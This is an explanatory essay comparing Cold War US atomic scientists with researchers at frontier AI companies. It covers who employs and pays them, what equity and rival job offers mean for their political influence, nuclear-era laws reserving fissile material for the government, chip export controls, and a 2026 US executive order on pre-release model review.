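# How AI researchers in private companies differ from Cold War government scientists, and which nuclear-era lessons still apply

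## The two groups of scientists and how to compare them

The atomic scientists were the physicists, chemists and engineers who worked on United States nuclear weapons, or advised the government about them, from the Second World War to the end of the Cold War. Many of them also tried to influence what the government did with the weapons, with mixed results. Politicians, journalists and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now cite them as a precedent for the people who build advanced AI, many of whom work for private companies. How useful the precedent is to an AI researcher who wants to influence policy depends on how similar the two groups are in the ways that determined how the atomic scientists fared.

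### The atomic scientists

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, including those that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. It grew out of small government studies that began in 1939, and the US Army greatly expanded it from 1942. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, says it cost about $2 billion, five times the original estimate, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of whom did not know what the work was for.

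Few of them were scientists. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists across the country, with perhaps a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Scientific work took only 8 percent of the budget, but more money could not easily have bought more of it. Ord treats elite scientists as a scarce resource in their own right, because no country could have found many more of them in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission (the splitting of an atomic nucleus, which releases energy) and the end of the war.

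In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five commissioners, took over the American nuclear program under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), it expanded the wartime laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, into a system of national laboratories and added new ones such as Brookhaven and Sandia. The people who worked there were "government scientists" only in a loose sense, since universities and companies ran the laboratories under contract and, as the National Academies note, employed the workers. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, and its weapons work passed to what became the Department of Energy in 1977.

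In late 1945, soon after the war ended, some Manhattan Project veterans founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which pressed for civilian control of nuclear research. It is now called the Federation of American Scientists.

### The AI researchers

A frontier AI company is a private firm that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) adopts a definition of "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Training such a model means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until it handles text, images or computer code well. This takes data centres full of specialised chips. Research staff choose the model's design, prepare the training data and try out ideas on smaller versions. Engineers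 keep the computing clusters running. Other employees test finished models for dangerous abilities, work on making them behave as intended (alignment research), or deal with governments.

The same firms sell what they make to the public, while Los Alamos had one customer, the U.S. government. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022, and it gained a million users in days and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024).

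People compare AI to nuclear technology for different purposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian nuclear technology, was a precedent for regulating AI. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* starts from that testimony. In a November 2025 executive order on using AI to speed up science, President Trump described the race for AI dominance as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares the scientists' warnings, arguing that the atomic scientists saw the danger better than anyone and felt they lacked the power to impose limits, and that frontier AI researchers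 are now raising similar alarms.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed the scholarly version of this argument. Hatz searched two bibliographic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the references in the selected works. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Forty-three works remained after Hatz excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed applying existing treaties or laws to particular uses such as AI weapons.

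These rules probably bias the sample toward authors who found the nuclear record useful. An author who studied it, decided it was useless for AI and stopped there would have had trouble qualifying, so the 43 works come largely from people who had found something in it to use.

Hatz sorted them into four problem areas:

- how societies handle a transformative technology in its early years, with most attention to the period from the discovery of fission to the early Cold War
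- international security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and also the favourite target
- domestic safety regulation, where authors borrow from nuclear power as well as from aviation, medicines and finance

None of these focuses on who paid the scientists, who could silence them, or when anyone listened to them. The closest in the review is Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried before and during the war to persuade colleagues to keep fission results secret. According to Hatz, Grace concluded that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best.

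The reviewed authors largely agree on how the two technologies differ. AI is software, while a bomb needs rare metals and large plants. AI progresses faster and is harder for outsiders to monitor. Private industry leads its development, while states controlled nuclear technology early on. There is also no consensus about AI's danger like the one many authors see after Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) adds some differences that come up less often in the sample. Accidents with AI may be harder to prevent than accidents with bombs or reactors, because AI is itself a complex adaptive system. The atomic bomb also arrived at the end of a catastrophic war, which made governments and the public unusually willing to consider drastic remedies.

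Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the spread, and setting up the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade. The supposedly clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology also took long negotiations to establish, and most later proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where it lay.

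Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two cases are not closely similar. It provides concepts such as mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. One group of authors adapted this idea to propose deterring any state from seizing a decisive lead in AI. The analogy also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Finally, the analogy makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed equally radical ones to Churchill and Roosevelt.

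That seems right, but an AI researcher deciding whether to sign an open letter, resign or take a government post needs history to help forecast what the act is likely to achieve. Similarity does matter for a forecast, at least in whatever made the act succeed or fail the first time.

### What historians object to

Historians have been more critical of the comparison. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), by Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, lists five things that the bomb project had and AI lacked. Physicists had already done the basic science before 1942, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence. The goal was well defined, and after the first test everyone knew that they had reached it, but AI researchers do not agree on how they would recognise general AI. Refugees from Europe had given the United States a rare concentration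 of experts, and the war effort could bring them into one project. The funding was unprecedented, at about $30 billion in 2019 prices. Finally, fear of a German bomb drove the work.

The point about money no longer holds, because the largest technology companies now each spend more than that in a year on data centres and equipment. The other points hold up better, but they mostly concern whether a government could get results in AI with another crash programme like that of 1942. An AI researcher can learn little from them about political influence.

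Some of the historians' corrections blur the contrast between state and private science. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, stresses that the Manhattan Project was mostly engineering and relied on industrial partners such as DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Wellerstein calls it a military-industrial complex before the term existed, with Los Alamos accounting for only 4 percent of the spending.

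Martin and Halina do acknowledge one similarity. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon of war and predicted an arms race if it did. The government used it anyway. Martin and Halina conclude that technical specialists often have little influence over how, when and why others use what they build, and they expect the same with AI.

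That may be true, but one ignored report is not enough to show it. Wellerstein's account suggests more specifically that the Chicago scientists failed because officials, in the name of secrecy, had confined questions of wartime policy to fewer than a dozen people and told most of Congress nothing. If so, their failure is a good guide only to situations in which a few officials can shut everyone else out.

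### A four-step test

The same treatment works for other lessons. It has four steps:

1. State the lesson as a claim that could turn out to be false.
2. Name the mechanism that produced the result in the nuclear case.
3. Name the condition that the mechanism needs in order to work.
4. Check whether that condition holds for AI.

A difference between the two cases counts as a disanalogy here only if it removes or changes the condition in step 3. For example, AI is software and a bomb is not, which may be decisive for a lesson about inspections but irrelevant to a lesson about resigning in protest.

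The second step is there because nuclear history happened only once, which Zaidi and Dafoe call the "n=1" problem. A single large shock might have changed the course of events, so they advise against using the final outcome as the main evidence and look instead at how decision-makers took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. The third step can follow the example of Vermeer's 2024 RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. Vermeer says nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. The report considers these specific conditions rather than whether AI is like nuclear technology in general.

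The test has four possible results. A lesson holds if the condition is present, and holds in changed form if the condition is present but works through different channels or at a different strength. It fails if the condition is absent. It reverses if the situation is the opposite of the original one, so that the same reasoning now supports the opposite course. The lesson of arms limitation may reverse. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, which gives rivals a reason to stop building. They see no obvious plateau of that kind for AI. If there is none, rivals have a reason to keep developing AI instead of stopping.

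### A worked example: secrecy and rivals

One claim is that secrecy will not stop rivals for long. The United States tested a fission bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. For intercontinental missiles, the gap was one year.

Spying helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but Ord cites estimates that it saved only one to two years. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviets detailed documents on the design of the plutonium bomb. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that the latest batch of intelligence ran to about 3,000 pages. Without spies, the Soviet bomb might have come in 1950 or 1951, still soon after the American one.

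Two other mechanisms must have mattered a great deal. The first is that competent people make the same discoveries independently. After the news of fission came out in January 1939, three physicists on two continents each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. The second is that one group's success shows others what is possible. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet government immediately scaled up its programme.

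The condition is therefore a rival with capable scientists, enough resources, and some way of learning what works. Not every wartime power met it. Wellerstein attributes the ignorance of Germany and its allies largely to their weak intelligence-gathering in the United States, and gives American security little credit.

The condition seems to hold for AI. Several well-funded companies compete, and each can see from the others' new products what is possible. *AI researchers' challenges*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects, describes people inside closed laboratories trying to track how quickly their unpublished ideas reached outsiders. They estimated 0 to 18 months for most of them. Ord's range for key ideas leaking from the American and British bomb programmes is similar, at roughly 2 months to 2 years. The post also contains a small counterpart to the physicists of 1939, since its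 author's project as an intern at DeepMind came out within a week of very similar work from Berkeley. This evidence is thin, because the estimate is informal and the examples given with it are techniques for running models efficiently, which may be easier to guess than the methods a company uses to train them.

The lesson probably holds in changed form, because what can leak is different. Soviet physicists who had the bomb's design still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough computers to run it. Ideas may leak about as fast as they did then, but a single theft of weights could wipe out a lead at once. Hatz, drawing on a study of computing power and AI governance, notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

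Ord concludes that research on AI safety and control has to happen alongside the work of making AI more powerful. Some people have proposed leaving it until just before AI reaches general intelligence. But if key ideas leak within two years even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, rivals will be close behind and the leader will have almost no time to spare.

Secrecy is easier to test than most subjects because all five major powers in the war had a bomb programme of some kind, and these can be compared. Ord describes this as something of a natural experiment. There is less evidence for lessons about scientists' political influence. There was only one American campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, after one war, and historians know much less about what Soviet officials thought of the proposals for international control. But the American record contains many separate decisions,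 made over several decades under different presidents and different degrees of secrecy. A mechanism that appears in several of these decisions deserves more trust than one inferred from the overall outcome.

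## Who employs the scientists

People usually contrast physicists who worked for the government with AI researchers who work for private companies. That contrast lumps together several things that can vary separately. The organisation that signs a scientist's contract may not be the one that supplies the money, and neither of them necessarily owns what the scientist discovers. For someone who is thinking of objecting in public or resigning, it matters at least as much what they stand to gain if the project succeeds and who else would hire them. In outline, the answers for the two groups are:

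| Question | Atomic scientists | Researchers at frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the contract? | Usually a university or an industrial firm | The AI company |
| Who ultimately pays? | The federal government | Investors, customers and, at Google DeepMind, a parent company |
| Who owns the results? | Mostly the federal government | The AI company |
| What does the scientist gain from success? | A salary, prestige and more money for the field | A salary, prestige and often shares worth millions of dollars |
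| Where can the scientist go? | Other laboratories and universities, mostly with the same patron | Rival companies, start-ups, universities and ordinary technology firms |

### Government money and private payrolls

The government owned Los Alamos, but the University of California ran it under contract from 1943 and later ran the second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, in the same way. Bomb designers at both laboratories were on the university's payroll. Engineers at the production sites mostly worked for companies. DuPont ran Hanford during the war, and General Electric took over in 1946. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide each ran a huge plant.

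Wellerstein estimates that the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge received about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's total spending, or some $1.6 billion, while Los Alamos received 4 percent, or $80 million. Judged by payrolls alone, the project would count as largely a private-sector undertaking.

Private contractors in the nuclear program carried few of the risks of private business and could expect few of its rewards. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any claim to patents. The government owned the plants and the material they produced, and scientists at the laboratories generally had to sign over their inventions too. A DuPont engineer at Hanford worked for a private company, but neither the engineer nor the company stood to get rich from success with plutonium.

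### What one patron could take away

The bomb benefited physicists as a profession, not as individuals. According to Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026), American physicists enjoyed nearly 25 years of unprecedented growth after the war. The public credited them with ending it, people widely agreed that national security required world leadership in physics, and government funding seemed unlimited. The atomic scientists therefore had a material interest in their project's success, but they could not sell that interest or take it to another employer.

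The boom ended abruptly around 1970. The Nixon administration made extraordinary cuts to federal science funding, while student opponents of the Vietnam War attacked physicists for their ties to the military. By 1973 the theorist Sidney Drell was calling the field "in deep trouble". The crash lasted 15 years and was worse for physics than the Great Depression. Young scientists left the field in large numbers, and veteran science advisers resigned from government posts.

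Dozens of universities and laboratories hired these physicists, but this gave them little protection because most of those employers depended on the same source of money and had to cut back together. American physics was close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Physicists could still find work, but many of the young ones had to leave physics to do so.

The crash better reflects the position of university physicists than that of weapons designers, because the deepest cuts were in basic science and the government still needed its weapons. It also hurt physicists across the field, whether or not they had criticised the government, which shows that a scientist who depends on one funder can lose a career without having offended anyone.

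### Where AI researchers work

In AI, the organisation that employs the researchers usually also raises the money and owns the product. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, to industry. Universities produced one alone and five with companies. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited, so the count does not cover every model. Industry's share of the most powerful models may well be higher, since companies train the models that use the most computing power.

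Most new researchers also go to industry, though industry's share of them is smaller than its share of AI models. Stanford HAI finds that of the people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75 percent took jobs in industry, 31.59 percent went to academia and 1.96 percent, or nine people, joined a government.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports that about 70 percent of 2020 graduates went to industry, up from 21 percent in 2004. The share kept rising for a while and then fell. Among graduates who went to industry, academia or government, 77 percent went to industry in 2022 and 65 percent in 2024. The share fell because the number who stayed in academia rose from 79 to 145, while the number hired by companies rose only from 280 to 288.

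That shift may not last. The Computing Research Association has 2025 figures for all computing doctorates, not only those in AI. Of the new US doctorates whose jobs it could trace, 61.7 percent went to industry, 32.2 percent to academia and 2.9 percent to government. In a fixed group of departments that it follows each year, industry's share dropped to 54.8 percent in 2024 and was back at 61.4 percent in 2025.

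Figures for new graduates leave out people who move to companies later. Brookings found that companies' hiring of AI professors from American computer science departments had increased eightfold since 2006. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) cites a count by The Atlantic of more than 80 professors, including some philosophers and economists, who left American universities over the past few years for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic.

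In published research, a university now ranks ahead of the companies. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* studied more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings. Peking University ranked first among their institutions, a place Google had held in 2022, and 41 percent of the researchers worked in China, compared with 34 percent in the United States. This may be partly because companies now publish less of their best work. Even so, many capable AI researchers work outside the companies. Bomb design never had a comparable group outside government programs.

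The money behind the companies is mostly private. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, and Brookings notes that US federal agencies spent or planned to spend the same amount on all AI in 2021. The sums are much larger now. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), dated 26 October, is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

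### Salaries, shares and scarce skills

Frontier AI companies pay employees mainly through a cash salary and equity. Equity is either shares in the company or options to buy shares at a fixed price, and its value depends on how the company does. It normally vests, or becomes the employee's property, in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Equity therefore gives employees a reason to stay and to want the company's value to rise.

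The 110 employees of OpenAI's British subsidiary received £87 million in wages and £168 million in equity in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report on the subsidiary's accounts. About two-thirds of the total was equity, and the average was about £2.3 million per employee, up from £1.1 million the year before. Pay varies widely within the office, because it also has sales and government affairs staff and the highest pay goes to researchers.

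OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, far more than at any other technology start-up, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. That was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Stock-based pay equaled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies.

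Meta made even larger, widely reported offers in mid-2025, when it set out to hire researchers from its rivals for a new laboratory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers above $100 million for the first year and up to $300 million over four years. Ruoming Pang, Apple's head of foundation models, moved to Meta for a package that Fortune (2025) put at more than $200 million. Slashdot's *Top AI Salaries Dwarf Those of the Manhattan Project*, quoting Ars Technica, describes a four-year offer of $250 million to the researcher Matt Deitke.

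Nobody outside the companies can be sure of these amounts. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* quotes a Meta spokesman who called the reports of $300 million packages false. But *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly confirmed Meta was making offers, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed they were real and called them cheap compared with the value at stake. It seems safe to believe that some offers were huge. A better guide to the ordinary senior researcher's pay is the range that TechSpot takes from the Financial Times, $3 million to $7 million a year in 2025.

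J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, earned $10,000 in 1943. PYMNTS's *AI Salaries Surpass Those of NBA Stars and A-Bomb Maker* converts that to $190,865 in today's money. The Deitke offer is more than 300 times as much per year, but it's an extreme case and Meta disputes reports of this kind. The bottom of the Financial Times range, about 16 times Oppenheimer's salary, is the sounder comparison because it describes many people who don't run anything as large as Los Alamos.

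Companies pay this much partly because nobody can write down everything it takes to train a good model. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a recipe, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. It includes how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training route to follow and many small tricks, and people learn most of it from failed runs. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, so a person who prevents a single mistake may be worth years of salary. A headhunter in the same article estimates that only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run.

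A somewhat different explanation is that a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival had the researcher. Much of the researcher's pay therefore depends on being able to help with whatever step is currently holding every company up. If the bottleneck moves, the researcher loses that premium despite being as able as before. Both explanations are probably right, and both require several companies that want the same people.

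Elite atomic physicists were at least as scarce as top AI researchers are now, but their scarcity made none of them rich because employers did not compete for them. One government did nearly all the hiring, in wartime, for work that no other employer could legally take over.

### Turning shares into money

An employee of a private company may have wealth on paper that they cannot spend. Their salary arrives every month, and the next group of investors sets a value on their options, but they have actual wealth only when an outsider pays cash for the shares. Some companies arrange tender offers, in which employees can sell part of their holdings to investors.

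A worse case for ordinary staff is the reverse acqui-hire, in which a large company recruits a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up. The leaders do well, but the remaining employees may hold options in a company that has lost the people who made it valuable.

Going public changes how much employees depend on their company. Fortune reports that OpenAI plans to go public and could make thousands of employees multimillionaires at or near its $830 billion valuation, and Anthropic has now filed for its own share sale. In the months before a company goes public, its employees presumably stand to lose an especially large amount by damaging its reputation. Once they've sold some shares, they may be able to live without any employer, which few atomic scientists could have done.

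At Anthropic, ownership may also bring formal power. The company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors and is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Scientists at Los Alamos had no comparable vote.

### Moving between rivals

AI researchers change employers often. In one year, according to a count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, partly because the research staff had grown by about 150 percent and new hires lower the median.

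Researchers can move between companies quickly. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced on 27 July 2026 that exhaustion had forced her to leave. Two days later, reports said she was joining OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). By 钟's account, within three days that June Google DeepMind lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, to OpenAI.

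California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes it easier to change jobs by refusing to enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor. Unvested equity should discourage people from leaving, but rivals can compensate recruits for the shares they forfeit. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers in 2025 included such compensation. For the most sought-after people, unvested shares are therefore mainly a cost to the next employer, while engineers whom no rival is recruiting would bear that cost themselves if they left.

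Researchers have a less varied choice of employers than their frequent moves suggest. Stanford HAI's list of the organisations with the most notable models in 2025 includes only six American companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the whole network as deeply insular, and finds that people who leave over safety tend to go to Anthropic or start something new. Researchers who object to how one company trains models can usually find another company, but they have fewer options at similar pay if they object to anyone training such models.

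*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) found that 2,189 of 3,502 American public companies had hired people with AI skills between 2010 and 2023. This suggests that a researcher who left the frontier companies could still find work in AI, whereas many young physicists in the 1970s could not stay in physics. The hires were mostly general AI staff rather than frontier researchers, so the figure is little help in estimating top salaries.

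### Whether "private" is the right word

The least important of the five differences is who signs the scientists' contracts. Neither group worked directly for the government, and a Hanford engineer had a private employer just as an OpenAI engineer does. The company now owns the results instead of the state, but in both cases someone other than the scientist owns them. The source of the money differs a good deal. The largest differences are in what a scientist gains from success and how many rivals want to hire them.

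Personal stake and rival employers therefore seem to matter more than whether the employer is private. The Manhattan Project offers a rough test, because it put private and non-private employees on the same job. A physicist on the University of California's payroll and an engineer on DuPont's had different kinds of employer, but this made little difference to their positions. Both had one patron, no share in the proceeds, and few other places to use what they had learned.

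Employees' equity varies widely within the private sector. The Decoder's comparison implies that employees of a typical large technology company received about $44,000 a year in stock before it went public, compared with $1.5 million at OpenAI. Equity also does not always rise with rank. Altman, who runs OpenAI, had no equity in it and a salary of about $76,000 as of February 2026, according to Fortune.

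The claim holds, with the reservation that private ownership makes a financial stake and rival employers possible but guarantees neither. Government laboratories cannot hand out shares, and rival employers exist only where the state lets several organisations do the work. This comparison covers only the two groups' circumstances. How far money influences what anyone says is a separate question with its own evidence.

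A large holding of unvested shares ties a researcher to one company's fortunes, but a good offer from a competitor loosens that tie. The scarcity of top researchers has already given some of them a say in company policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission, according to 新智元. If he is right, high pay may affect a company's internal debates by changing who takes part in them.

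Competition protects researchers from their own employer much better than it protects them from a slump in the whole industry. Their high salaries appear to depend on the cash flow of a few very large companies. The four biggest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026. Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in, and technology companies are borrowing much more than they did a year ago. If AI revenue disappoints, these companies would probably all cut back at once, as universities did when federal funding for physics fell sharply.

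A researcher who accuses one company of carelessness can therefore still expect job offers from its competitors. But persuading the public that the whole industry should slow down may lower the value of the researcher's own shares and of every competing offer. When they argue for a slowdown, AI researchers are in much the same position as physicists with a single patron, and they usually have far more money to lose.

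## Who controls the technology

A researcher who wants the whole AI industry to slow down has to work out who could make it. For nuclear weapons, the usual answer is the government, because it had a monopoly in three senses. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Within the country, the federal government was by law the only owner of bombs and their fissile material. The armed forces were also the only customer for Los Alamos's designs.

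The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons but did not change who could own plutonium in the United States. Private firms gained the right to own nuclear materials in 1964, but the government is still the only lawful American owner of nuclear weapons and their only buyer. Domestic ownership probably mattered most to atomic scientists with views on weapons policy, because it determined whom they had to persuade.

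### What the law reserved for the government

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all "fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced in the future. A person who lawfully produced some in a private experiment would get compensation for it but could not own it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms into nuclear power.

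| | 1946 act | 1954 act |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | Only the government may make or own them, and production needs the President's consent every year | No real change |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | The government owns all of it and may lend it to researchers | The government still owns all of it but may license firms to hold and use it |
| Plants that make these materials | The government owns them, except small research facilities; contractors may run them | Firms may own them under licence |
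| Power reactors | In practice, no private ownership | Firms may own them under licences of up to 40 years |
| Uranium ore | Private miners may dig it but need a licence to sell it | Much the same |
| Patents | None for inventions useful only in weapons or in making the materials | The ban covers weapons only |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 indirectly kept private firms out of nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission could license devices that used fissionable material, but generally not if they also produced it. An ordinary uranium reactor turns part of its fuel into plutonium, which is fissionable, so a private company could not own one of commercial size.

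The act restricted research less than production. It directed the commission to support private research, and its ban on making weapons expressly exempted weapons research. The commission could lend material to outside researchers, but never enough for a bomb, and had to recall it from anyone who ignored the safety rules. So even without the secrecy rules on Restricted Data, a private physicist with a better bomb design would not have had enough material to build it.

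Contractors had to accept frequent inspections, follow the commission's security rules and get permission to subcontract. They owned neither the plants nor the material, so they could not take either with them if they left.

The 1954 act gave private companies less control over nuclear technology than its reputation suggests. A utility could own its reactor, but the United States owned the fuel and charged the utility for using it. The government also bought any plutonium the reactor produced, at a price set by the commission. Foreign-controlled companies could not get a licence. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the materials, but a clause of that law, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, preserved the government's existing powers to regulate them. The government was therefore able to give up ownership of the fuel while keeping most of its control over it.

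### How AI compares

No country has had a monopoly on AI like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb until 1949. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot train models that trail the best American ones by months. A monopoly on AI is also harder to define. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude weapon changes that country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The article allows for one exception, which would be a breakthrough to superintelligence that gave the first country to reach it a lasting advantage.

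The two cases differ most in who owns the technology at home. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors own their models, and no American law reserves any class of model or training method for the government. Some developers, including the leading Chinese ones, also publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough computers can run the models, alter them and pass them on. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, no agency can recall them the way the Atomic Energy Commission could demand its plutonium back from a careless laboratory.

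The government is also a minor customer. Businesses and members of the public buy most of what the AI companies sell, and they have their own interests in keeping it available. Los Alamos had no customers who could sue to keep its products available, but when a government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June 2026, the first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech.

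### Could a state hold AI as it held the bomb?

AI Frontiers argues that the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons could not work for AI. The argument depends on whether a technology is "excludable", meaning that someone can keep others from getting it. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. The nuclear system is, on this account, essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. AI has no such ingredient. Knowledge of how to train a model spreads by copying, a trained model is itself software, and companies make money by distributing it as widely as possible.

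People who favour controlling AI through its hardware argue that advanced chips are an ingredient governments can control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. If a few governments acted together, they could decide who gets to train the largest models.

AI Frontiers rejects this reply. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American controls. The export ban gives Chinese companies a strong reason to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Cheaper models that lag the frontier may also be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, so a country denied the best chips may lose little. The article adds that using ever more computing power might stop working, though the companies'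 spending on data centres suggests they expect it to continue working.

Most of these are good reasons to doubt that one country can keep AI from another for long. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a government can control the companies on its own territory, where the obstacles are mainly political and legal. A data centre that costs billions of dollars and draws as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide and impossible to smuggle. A government that wanted to copy the 1946 act could let anyone own some chips and reserve the largest clusters for itself or its licensees, much as the commission lent out plutonium in amounts too small for a bomb. Such a law would not affect weights that someone has already published, nor would it stop rivals abroad.

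Controlling a technology abroad may be worthwhile even if the control is temporary. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. Whether that is enough depends on what the country plans to do with the time.

### The order of June 2026

The American government has not tried to own AI, but in 2026 it began to involve itself in the release of new models, at first on terms it called voluntary.

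President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It tells several agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

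The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer can decline to take part in a voluntary system. The criteria could also be too narrow, or 30 days too short to find problems. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and the sensitive details the government stores could attract hackers. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, so the government was becoming a keener buyer of the models as well as a reviewer of them.

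The NSA has a central role. By August, one of its top officials was saying that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, though its deputy director would not say which companies had joined the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

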